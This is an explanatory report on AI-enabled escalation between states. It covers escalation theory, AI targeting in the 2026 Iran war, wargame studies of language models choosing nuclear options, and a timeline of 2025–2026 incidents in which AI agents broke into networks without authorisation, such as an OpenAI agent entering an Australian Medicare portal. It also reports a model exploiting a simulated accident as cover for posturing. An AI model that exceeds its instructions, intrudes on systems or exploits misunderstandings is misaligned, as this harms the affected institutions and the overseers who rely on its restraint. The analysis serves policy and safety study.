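# Can states detect and contain security escalation driven by AI?

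## What is AI-enabled escalation, and what must a state do to contain it?

AI-enabled escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict in which the action, advice or speed of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a material cause. Strategists have studied escalation since the early Cold War, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind, and AI adds new ways for escalation to start. Armed forces now use AI to find targets and advise commanders. AI agents, which are systems that use tools to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, can break into computer networks, and some did so without authorisation in 2026. Nobody has publicly shown that an AI system caused one state to escalate against another. Concern is based on simulations, incidents that stayed small, and older crises in which accidents or bad information played a part.

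Containment means stopping an incident, or an exchange between states, from spreading or intensifying. This depends largely on whether government officials can find out what happened and act on it before the other side retaliates.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

A conflict escalates when its intensity or scope grows past a threshold that at least one participant considers significant, according to *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a study by the research organisation RAND for the United States Air Force. In 1995, for example, NATO planners in Bosnia picked cruise missiles for an air-defence target simply because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian leaders saw this first use of them as a major escalation.

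In *On Escalation* (1965), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, with nuclear weapons in use on more than half of them. Morgan and colleagues point out that the ladder is useful but misleading. Rivals may disagree about which of two steps is higher, and states sometimes escalate without meaning to, whereas people don't climb ladders by accident. Morgan and colleagues prefer the image of climbers crossing a steep ravine face, with the worst war at the bottom.

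The escalation ladder best describes deliberate escalation, in which a state knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain. In the First World War, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to cripple the British war economy.

Inadvertent escalation also starts with a deliberate act, but whoever takes it does not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. In the best-known hypothetical case, the political scientist Barry Posen warned that a conventional war in Europe could push leaders towards decisions they never meant to make (*Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, 1982). NATO would attack Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines for ordinary military reasons. Moscow, seeing its early warning and means of retaliation shrink, might fear a nuclear first strike and use its own nuclear weapons while it still could. Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, treats such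 pressure as a natural part of conventional fighting that can arise without an accident or a wish for nuclear war. Something similar happened in Korea in 1950. United Nations forces drove north, Washington dismissed the chance that China would step in, and China sent its army. Historians long thought that the approach to the Yalu river had provoked Beijing, but later work on Chinese records points to the 38th parallel, much further south.

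Accidental escalation follows from an act that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940 a small group of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities.

Each form of escalation needs a different remedy. A state can deter deliberate escalation with threats or defences. Threats don't stop a rival from crossing a threshold it doesn't know exists, so the state must make the threshold clear. To reduce accidents, it needs training, reliable equipment and strict rules on the use of force. Morgan and colleagues add that these remedies can conflict, since forces on high alert to deter an attack may have more accidents. Because the remedies differ, a government that mistakes an accident for an attack will probably choose the wrong response.

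The risk should not be overstated, because truly inadvertent wars, which break out without policymakers' authorisation, are rare, according to *Wars Are Not Accidents* from the MIT Center for International Studies. Even after the bombers' mistake in 1940, it took a government's order to raid Berlin. If someone nearly always makes the decision, giving that person better information can still prevent war.

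### Where AI comes in

One way AI can drive escalation is through military systems that advise or act. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sorts current and near-term uses into intelligence analysis, decision support, weapons and cyber operations. Some are already in service. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes the Maven Smart System, which NATO uses for intelligence and surveillance, and Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which use satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage for targeting. Such software is called a decision-support system when it leaves the decision to people. Human control is a weaker safeguard when people accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the Chinese scholar Sun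 Chenghao writes in a reply to Sisson that in many systems nominally under human control, the human role is often reduced to formal approval.

Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into the phases of initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis can begin with a technical failure, such as an error that engineers can trace, an untraceable error inside an opaque model, or a distorted signal from the natural world. It can also begin when a government uses a system provocatively, knowingly or not. The danger compounds in the response phase, because the injured state may answer with its own AI-enabled systems, which could also fail or be misused. All three forms of escalation fit this scheme. A drone that misidentifies a ship can escalate by accident. A targeting system that ranks options by military effect could propose something like the cruise missile of 1995, and a commander who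 approved it would escalate inadvertently.

Cyber operations by AI agents are a second route to escalation. Lonergan notes that AI can automate breaking into a rival's systems, evading detection and delivering malicious software, though it can also speed up the defenders. The difficult case for escalation is an agent that exceeds its instructions. The victim sees an intrusion from abroad but cannot tell from the damage whether an intelligence service ordered it, a criminal carried it out for hire or a company lost control of a test.

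The remaining route is false information in a crisis, which can cause escalation without AI controlling a weapon or attacking a network. An essay on the website China-US Focus warns that AI can produce masses of false audio, video and news to disrupt a rival's decision-making. Colin Kahl, also replying to Sisson, worries about official channels and proposes that Washington and Beijing promise not to simulate each other's communications and agree on ways to verify a voice or a text. States have acted on false reports before. In August 1964 two American destroyers off North Vietnam fired for hours at attackers who were not there. The United States launched air strikes in response, and Congress authorised the use of force within days. Morgan and colleagues observe that retaliation for a false report resembles accidental escalation, although the retaliation is deliberate.

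No one knows how often any of this would happen. Sisson finds no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of even a broad category of AI-powered crisis. Lonergan writes that researchers have yet to explore what triggers AI-enabled escalation and what patterns it follows. Lonergan also argues that AI could help deterrence by giving states a more accurate picture of each other.

### What the state has to do, and who does it

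The government has to do the same work whichever route escalation takes. The division of labour below is typical, but it varies by country.

| Step | The task | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See that an incident is happening and that an AI system is involved | The developer or the cyber agency; for weapons, the military command |
| Attribute | Establish who or what caused it, and whether a government ordered it | The intelligence service, with the cyber agency and the developer's records |
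| Decide | Choose between halting, explaining, waiting and retaliating | The head of government; the military command within its standing orders |
| Communicate | Tell the other side what happened and what comes next | The foreign ministry, the head of government or a military hotline |
| Stop | Halt the system, or the exchange of blows | The military command for weapons; the developer or computing provider for an agent |
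| Recover | Restore services, stand forces down, correct the cause | The operators of the damaged systems, the cyber agency, the military command |

Much can go wrong in the handovers between these bodies. Detection depends heavily on private companies. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that it relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited outside validation. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which the developer sees the trigger, such as the theft of a model, but not the harm, which happens on other people's systems. The victim's cyber agency can see the harm but may not know what triggered it.

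Someone must then report the incident to senior officials, who cannot deliberate over it otherwise. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident (one in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI) should trigger an emergency response. The most senior officials can rehearse their part through exercises such as a series at RAND, in which participants play the senior officials of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to a crisis over advanced AI.

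A commander can order a battery to cease fire, but stopping an agent that runs on rented computers in another country may require a provider's cooperation or a legal order. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. Halting the system does not stop the other government from acting, so the state must also communicate with that government. Recovery matters beyond the single incident. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, so a state could face the next one while still repairing the damage from the last.

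### The timing condition

A state can do every step competently and still be too late. Containment before the other side responds requires that

time to notice + time to attribute + time to decide + time to act < time until the other side responds,

with the clock on both sides of the inequality starting at the incident. Acting here covers both the message to the other capital and the order that halts the system.

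Two hypothetical incidents, with invented figures, illustrate AI-enabled escalation. In the first, an air-defence battery with AI target recognition mistakenly fires at a neighbouring state's patrol aircraft, and after ten minutes that state's local commander is ready to return fire. In the second, a company's AI agent enters the control network of a foreign electricity operator, and after ten days the foreign government is ready to retaliate.

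| Invented figures | Missile fired in error | Intrusion by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 minute | 3 days |
| Attribute | 4 minutes | 8 days |
| Decide | 15 minutes | 1 day |
| Act | 2 minutes | 1 day |
| Total | 22 minutes | 13 days |
| Other side responds after | 10 minutes | 10 days |

Both states fail. In the exchange that lasts minutes, the decision takes 15 of the 22 minutes. The crew sees the launch at once and the battery's records soon show that nobody ordered it, but reaching someone with authority takes much longer. Even if attribution were instant, the total would still be 18 minutes. If the government has authorised a duty officer in advance to halt the battery and telephone the other side, the decision might take two minutes, which would cut the total to nine, just fast enough.

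In the exchange that unfolds over days, attribution takes 8 of the 13 days. A head of government who decided instantly would save one day and still miss the deadline by two. Halving the attribution time would cut the total to nine days, but that requires the developer's logs, a legal right to obtain them and analysts who can read them, none of which is easy to arrange during a crisis.

The inequality is only approximate in real crises. A commander can often halt a system before knowing why it misfired, so attribution need not delay stopping it, though the other side will still want an explanation. The right-hand side can also change, since an early message that an investigation is under way may persuade a rival to wait, if the rival believes it. Automation has the opposite effect. The Belfer Center paper warns that relying too heavily on AI in decisions risks unintended engagements and leaves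 less room for timely diplomacy. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI malfunction could spread across networks in minutes, where an industrial accident takes hours or days. If that forecast is right, some cyber incidents would combine the speed in the left-hand column of figures with the slow attribution in the right-hand column.

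### Institutional capacity

Institutional capacity is the legal authority, staff, information, technical means and practised procedures that a body needs to do a task in time. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability, which is a function that a crisis requires, such as containing a deployed model, from capacity, which is how much of that capability a given government has. The paper suggests imagining that an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers today, then asking who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need. A government that cannot give specific answers has a gap in its preparedness, even if its strategy documents cover such a crisis.

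An agency or a written plan is weak evidence of readiness because it shows only that someone foresaw a need. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. This shows that the authorities take the danger seriously, but not how quickly a ministry could trace a runaway agent outside working hours. Britain's experience with pandemics shows how preparations can fall short. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations did not anticipate the asymptomatic spread of COVID-19. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sensibly treats a plan, coordination between agencies, exercises with AI scenarios and the handling of real incidents as separate items.

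Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 capabilities against a library of scenarios to examine whether a competent government could improvise the ones it lacks. All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once with no substitute, so lacking any one could make the whole response fail. The researchers did the rating themselves, scored each capability at most twice and treat the results as tentative. Chatham House, the London research institute, similarly argues that complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis, so states should have situation-specific tools ready. The timing condition also supports preparing in advance, since every power or contact that officials must create during the incident adds to its left-hand side.

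### Why the public evidence is partial

Outsiders judging how well states detect and contain AI-driven escalation see a skewed sample of incidents. An intelligence service that traces a rogue AI agent, or a command that halts a faulty weapon before anyone fires back, has reason to classify the success because publicity would reveal its methods. Companies and ministries have reason to keep quiet about failures, and incidents that nobody notices go unreported. The public mostly learns about incidents that a company disclosed, a victim complained about or a journalist found.

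Military cases are especially likely to be missed. Gomez and colleagues used ten cases to test criteria for escalating AI incidents to international attention. A case of military AI targeting failed the second criterion because their framework follows existing regulation, which excludes military uses, not because the incident was trivial. In his reply to Sisson, Sun Chenghao says nobody can calculate the probability of a crisis because there is a lack of data on real AI failures in military settings.

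The history of nuclear weapons suggests that the public record can lag years behind events. Morgan and colleagues cite Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, published in 1993, after the Cold War had ended, which documented a number of Cold War accidents with American nuclear forces. Some created the potential for escalation and others could have done so during a crisis, though none got out of control. A lack of public reports about military AI incidents is therefore poor evidence that nothing has gone wrong. It is equally poor evidence that governments have a secret ability to contain escalation, and a government that claims this ability should expect people to ask for exercises, audits or declassified cases.

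## Do AI systems make escalation faster or more likely?

AI has made some military attacks faster, but it is harder to tell whether it makes escalation more likely. Armed forces have used it mainly in wars that governments chose to fight, and most direct evidence of how AI models behave in a crisis comes from games. In theory, AI could worsen a crisis by leaving leaders less time to decide, leading officials to trust a wrong output, sending signals that the other side misreads, or setting off automated defences that react to each other.

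### Less time to decide

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's language model Claude. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report, based on unnamed sources, that the system suggested hundreds of targets with exact coordinates, ranked them by importance, and cut weeks of planning to almost real time. The system also recommends weapons and assesses the legal grounds for a strike, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), also citing the *Post*, attributes part of that speed to AI.

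Fear of a fast attack can destabilise a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) explains how this fear could affect nuclear policy. A state that fears losing a conventional war very quickly may doubt that its leaders will have time for a reasoned nuclear decision, or survive to make one. It might therefore plan to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles land, or authorise local commanders in advance to launch on their own judgement. Either policy saves time by removing a check that could catch a false alarm. People making decisions in a hurry also rely more on intuition and less on deliberation.

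Under the timing condition, a faster attacker leaves the defender less time to respond, so the defender keeps up by deciding faster. This can happen without an AI system malfunctioning or giving bad advice. As Horowitz notes, the effect depends on how fast each side believes the other to be, so an exaggerated reputation for speed could do the same damage.

### Trusting a wrong output

Automation bias can lead people to act on a technical error. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which participants who did a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, Patriot air-defence crews fired on their own side because they wrongly trusted the system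 to tell friend from foe.

An early-warning system could fail in a similar way. Its designers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there is no large record of real ones, so unusual conditions might cause errors. Suppose it reports a launch that hasn't happened. The officer on watch has minutes to decide and has seen the system get things right for years, so he passes the alert on. To the next official, it looks like a warning that a person has already checked. Horowitz points out that in 1983 a Soviet officer reported such an alert as a malfunction, and that a successor who trusted the machine more might not.

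Language models may make people even more trusting. Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, “war”* that leaders may mistake a model's fluent text for reasoned and even ethical judgement, and so defer to it more readily. David Leslie, an ethics professor quoted in The Decoder, warns that people who approve a strike can feel detached from its consequences because a machine did the thinking.

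Training should help. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI were more likely to trust it too much. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. They also need time to do so. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although many analysts can work at once and may have checked some targets long before the war.

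### Signals that the other side misreads

Horowitz notes that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is, and that it is hard to convince anyone that software acted by accident. If a navigation fault sends a drone across a border, a rival may therefore treat the crossing as a deliberate test of its resolve. Conversely, if drones often stray, a government may dismiss a deliberate warning as another fault.

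Surveillance can also send an unintended signal. AI that combines data from drones, satellites and undersea sensors could help a state track mobile missile launchers and submarines. A nuclear power relies on these weapons for its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If it believes a rival can find them, it may feel the same pressure to fire first that Posen foresaw for Moscow in the Cold War.

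Horowitz doubts that AI will make these weapons easy to destroy. A launcher can move in the time it takes an attacker to relay the launcher's position and send a missile. Underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, and watching even the known chokepoints would take a great many sensors. These are good reasons for a calm government to stay confident that its weapons would survive an attack. But a government in a crisis could lose that confidence well before the technology works, and losing it creates the pressure to strike first.

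### Automated defences that react to each other

Erskine and Miller describe how a state could, in effect, delegate the start of a conflict to machines. Autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles from rival states could interact in ways neither side intended, or an automated system could respond to a cyberattack with an attack of its own.

Suppose two states patrol the same strait with armed drones. One drone moves closer to identify the other, which classifies the approach as hostile and jams the first drone's sensors. The first drone's rules treat jamming as an attack, so it fires. Both drones have followed their instructions. Each may have passed every test, but nobody has tested them together because rivals don't share software. The exchange could end before either headquarters learns of it.

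Only limits that the designers had built in could stop such an exchange in time. A stock market can suspend trading when automated traders react to one another and drive prices down, but nobody has that authority over two rival navies. The two governments would still have to decide whether to retaliate for the lost drone, so the machines could start a clash without making a war inevitable. Erskine and Miller present this kind of interaction as a plausible danger, but there is much less evidence for it than for automation bias.

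### What models do in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran wargames in which language models controlled invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that in these games most models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

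*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each led one of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options, without numbers to show which were more severe.

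| Threshold crossed, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

These percentages are based on only 14 plays per model, counting both sides of the game each model played against itself. The bottom row represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In his main text, Payne attributes GPT-5.2's two cases to simulated accidents, in which the simulation replaced the model's chosen action with a more extreme one, but some of his footnotes record full nuclear war as the model's own choice. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had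 already chosen a severe nuclear option.

None of the models ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Threats also rarely made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe the next move.

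Accidents in the simulation also sent misleading signals. At least one occurred in 86% of games, and only the side that suffered it knew it was an accident. Models sometimes exploited the misunderstanding instead of trying to correct it. In one game, Claude reasoned that an accidental escalation might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, since the opponent would see both as part of one strategy. An AI adviser that behaved this way might advise a government to stay silent when an explanation would calm the crisis.

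Deadlines seemed to make escalation much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. The two kinds of game used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Even so, a model that passes a safety test without time pressure may behave differently in a crisis with a deadline.

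Jensen and colleagues asked much simpler questions, but many more of them. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In each escalation scenario, eight models each recommended one of five options to a nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the state and the wording, and asked every question five times with the options in random order. This produced 380,560 responses across all 151 scenarios.

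The models chose nuclear use in under 2% of escalation responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of responses that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. The share averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this gap is not necessarily a bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines.

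The models were also inconsistent. All five of a model's answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Three of the eight models recommended nuclear options significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike.

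In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) changed only the language of the prompt. Each of nine models advised a fictional nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest over a resource with an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. Touchent had scripted the previous nine rounds. A launch would destroy the opponent and guarantee victory without retaliation. In one version, the state was already winning easily and would gain nothing it needed by launching. Touchent ran this version 30 times for each model in each language.

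| Share of runs with a nuclear launch when already winning | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

The language the model reasoned in seemed to matter more than the language of the prompt. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt and told it to reason in English, it launched in 93% of runs. When told to reason in Japanese about the same prompt, it launched in 37%. With no instruction about which language to reason in, it launched in 40% of runs on the English prompt, so the instruction itself had a large effect. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so subtle differences in wording could explain part of the result for the Claude models, though Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese.

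### From a game to a command system

All three 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, so comparing them shows how much the test affects the result. The model launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's contest and used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, but chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. The units differ, since a long game gives the model more chances to cross a threshold than a single question does. Even allowing for this, GPT-5.2 clearly has no single rate of nuclear use.

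The rules explain much of the difference. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and made a launch the certain way to win. Several models refused to answer when he asked them directly about a nuclear strike, so he presented the choice as a move in an academic game. In Payne's tournament, restrained play usually led to defeat. GPT-5.2 was cautious in the open-ended games and lost all four that it played against other models. Payne's instructions also gave one of the two leaders an unpredictable, risk-tolerant character, so some of the aggression may have come from playing that role.

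A short menu can also distort the results by leaving out possible responses. The models that Jensen and colleagues tested could not propose a conditional deal, consult allies or ask for more information. When the researchers repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Across all the subjects in the benchmark, most of the alternatives the models offered resembled a listed option, often with conditions attached.

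None of the 2026 studies included human players, so they cannot show whether people under the same rules would have been more restrained. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison, but with older models and no nuclear weapons. In a real headquarters, intelligence officers, lawyers and commanders could also challenge a recommendation before it reached a political leader. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues.

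The simulations are therefore useful mainly as evidence that models give unstable advice, not as forecasts of what states will do. A planner who asks a model once will not know that it might have given the opposite answer a minute later, and allies who work in different languages could receive different recommendations about the same crisis. Human review protects against this only if reviewers notice the inconsistency, and automation bias makes that less likely. Jensen and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether models' tendencies change people's decisions.

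### The case that AI could calm a crisis

Horowitz argues that many warnings about AI and nuclear weapons assume that states will act against their own interests. Armed forces want their systems to work, and they test them rigorously before use. Leaders want to control how far a conflict escalates, so they have good reason not to hand nuclear decisions to a machine. People also make fatal mistakes when they are tired, angry or badly trained, and a good algorithm could prevent some of them.

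AI could also give leaders more time. If software detects a missile launch or identifies a false alert sooner, they have more minutes to consider their response carefully before the missiles would arrive. Better intelligence could have a similar effect by showing that a rival's troop movements are an exercise.

Horowitz's main argument is that a state confident in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, gains little from a system that trades reliability for speed. It can wait, check an alert and keep people in charge. A state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in a first strike has more reason to automate. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted, and he sees Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons as consistent with this logic. Autocratic governments may also want to automate because they worry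 that soldiers will disobey an order to launch.

He expects the danger to change as the technology matures. Automation bias is worst at first, when people may trust AI more than it deserves. After accidents or disappointments, they may trust it too little and ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their trust should match what the system can do. Pessimists and optimists could therefore both be right about the same technology at different times.

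This is a strong argument against the idea that every nuclear power will rush to automate, but it is least reassuring about the states that feel least secure. It also depends on states being confident in their security, and AI could weaken that confidence. Horowitz accepts that AI surveillance would become a greater risk if sensors, batteries and communications improved faster than experts expect. The extra minutes also calm a crisis only if leaders use them to think, and in Iran the United States used its speed to strike more targets.

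Horowitz writes that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability, because armed forces have only begun to add AI to nuclear systems. His argument is also mostly about nuclear weapons, whereas the AI that armed forces already rely on in combat is used mainly in conventional war.

### Evidence from current wars

The war in Iran is the best-documented case of a large military using generative AI in combat. President Trump ordered the attack, so neither an accident nor a machine's decision started the war. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that 13,000 targets were struck in the first month. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that targeting systems are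 meant to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

AI may well have made the opening of that war more intense. But to call this AI-enabled escalation, we would need to know how many targets planners could have struck in a day without Maven, and this can't be determined from reports that part of the speed was due to AI. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

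It is also hard to tell whether AI caused the campaign's deadliest known error. On the first day, a missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 165 deaths, a figure that had not been independently verified, according to The Decoder. The Bulgarian news article *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* (Money.bg) reports a preliminary Pentagon finding that an American cruise missile probably hit the school because the military used outdated coordinates. That account is second-hand, and the investigation was still open. If it is correct, the old data could have misled a human planner as easily as an AI model, though a planner with more time might have noticed that the building was no longer part of the military site next door.

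A Ukrainian drone developer says in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) that the Minab strike exposed a known danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Erskine and Miller note that Israel's use of software to recommend targets in Gaza has made such systems notorious. Both wars matter for the safety of civilians and the conduct of war, but they reveal less about escalation between states, because a targeting system can select the wrong building in a war already under way without changing either government's decision about how far to escalate.

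The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is closer to the case that worries strategists, because both countries have nuclear weapons and both sent drones across the border. Drones alone are weak evidence of AI-enabled escalation, since people may steer them and choose every target. To trace an escalation to AI in any of these wars, an investigator would need to know what the system recommended or did, who acted on it, and whether they would have chosen differently without it. Most of that evidence is in classified military records.

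## Who noticed the AI security incidents of 2025 and 2026?

In the best-documented AI security incidents of 2025 and 2026, a company noticed first and governments found out later, in one case after almost three months. Several governments detected AI-assisted attacks on their own networks in autumn 2026 but have not publicly said who was behind them. None of these cases became a clash between states.

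The table lists the main cases by start date, or by the date somebody noticed them if the start date is unknown. Delays in brackets run from the start of the incident.

| Case | Began | Who noticed | Who attributed it | When a government learned | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude | Unknown; noticed mid-September 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic, to a Chinese state-sponsored group | Unknown; public on 13 November 2025 | Anthropic |
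| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic, to its own models | Unknown; public on 30 July (91 to 120 days) | Unknown |
| Breaches during a Google test | May 2026 | Unknown | Google, to its own model | Unknown | Unknown |
| Breach during a Meta test | Unknown | Unknown | Meta, to its own model | Unknown | Unknown |
| Medicare portal, Australia | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI, to its own agent | 10 September (84 days) | Nobody at the time; Services Australia closed the portal on 15 September |
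| Probing of US government sites | Summer 2026 | Unknown | OpenAI, to its own agents | Unknown; public by 25 September | Unknown |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI, to its own agents, on 20 July (9 days) | By 16 July (5 days at most) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| European Commission | Unknown; noticed 22 October 2026 | The Commission | Nobody publicly | 22 October | The Commission, at least in part |
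| UK Department for Work and Pensions | Unknown; noticed 25 November 2026 | The department | Nobody publicly | 25 November | The department |
| Canada's export permit system | Unknown; noticed 25 November 2026 | The Canadian government | Nobody publicly | 25 November | Global Affairs Canada |

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient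 records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Nobody noticed when an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal in June. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched the records of billions of earlier runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare breach. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. Marles met OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that month and says Altman did not mention the breach, according to a *Guardian* report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

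| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach, 18 June | OpenAI's security team documents it, 12 August | 55 at most |
| OpenAI's record, 12 August | Email to Services Australia, 10 September | 29 at least |
| Email, 10 September | Australian Signals Directorate learns of it, 15 September | 5 |
| Signals Directorate, 15 September | Prime minister's office learns of it, 19 September | 4 |
| Prime minister's office, 19 September | Public announcement, 24 September | 5 |

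The first two rows add up to the 84 days between the dates that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave. (The count is 83 days in Canberra time, because it was already early morning on 19 June there when the agent broke in.) Even if every Australian official had acted within the hour, the government would have learned of the breach 84 days after it happened.

OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am at an address where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, and its staff read the email nearly 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They began testing OpenAI's claim on Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's signals intelligence and cyber agency) and took the portal offline.

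Services Australia rated the impact as low and concentrated on repairs. On the ninth day, an aide to the responsible minister asked whether the agency had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute, a government body that had opened earlier that year. The agency had not, and the aide suggested doing so soon because "we will get asked when they were advised".

OpenAI had made a similar judgement. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later explained that staff saw the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Both organisations treated an AI agent's break-in at a foreign government like an ordinary software flaw, which helps to explain why the news went to an inbox for bug reports. In a dispute between rival states, ministers and diplomats would have needed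 the news first.

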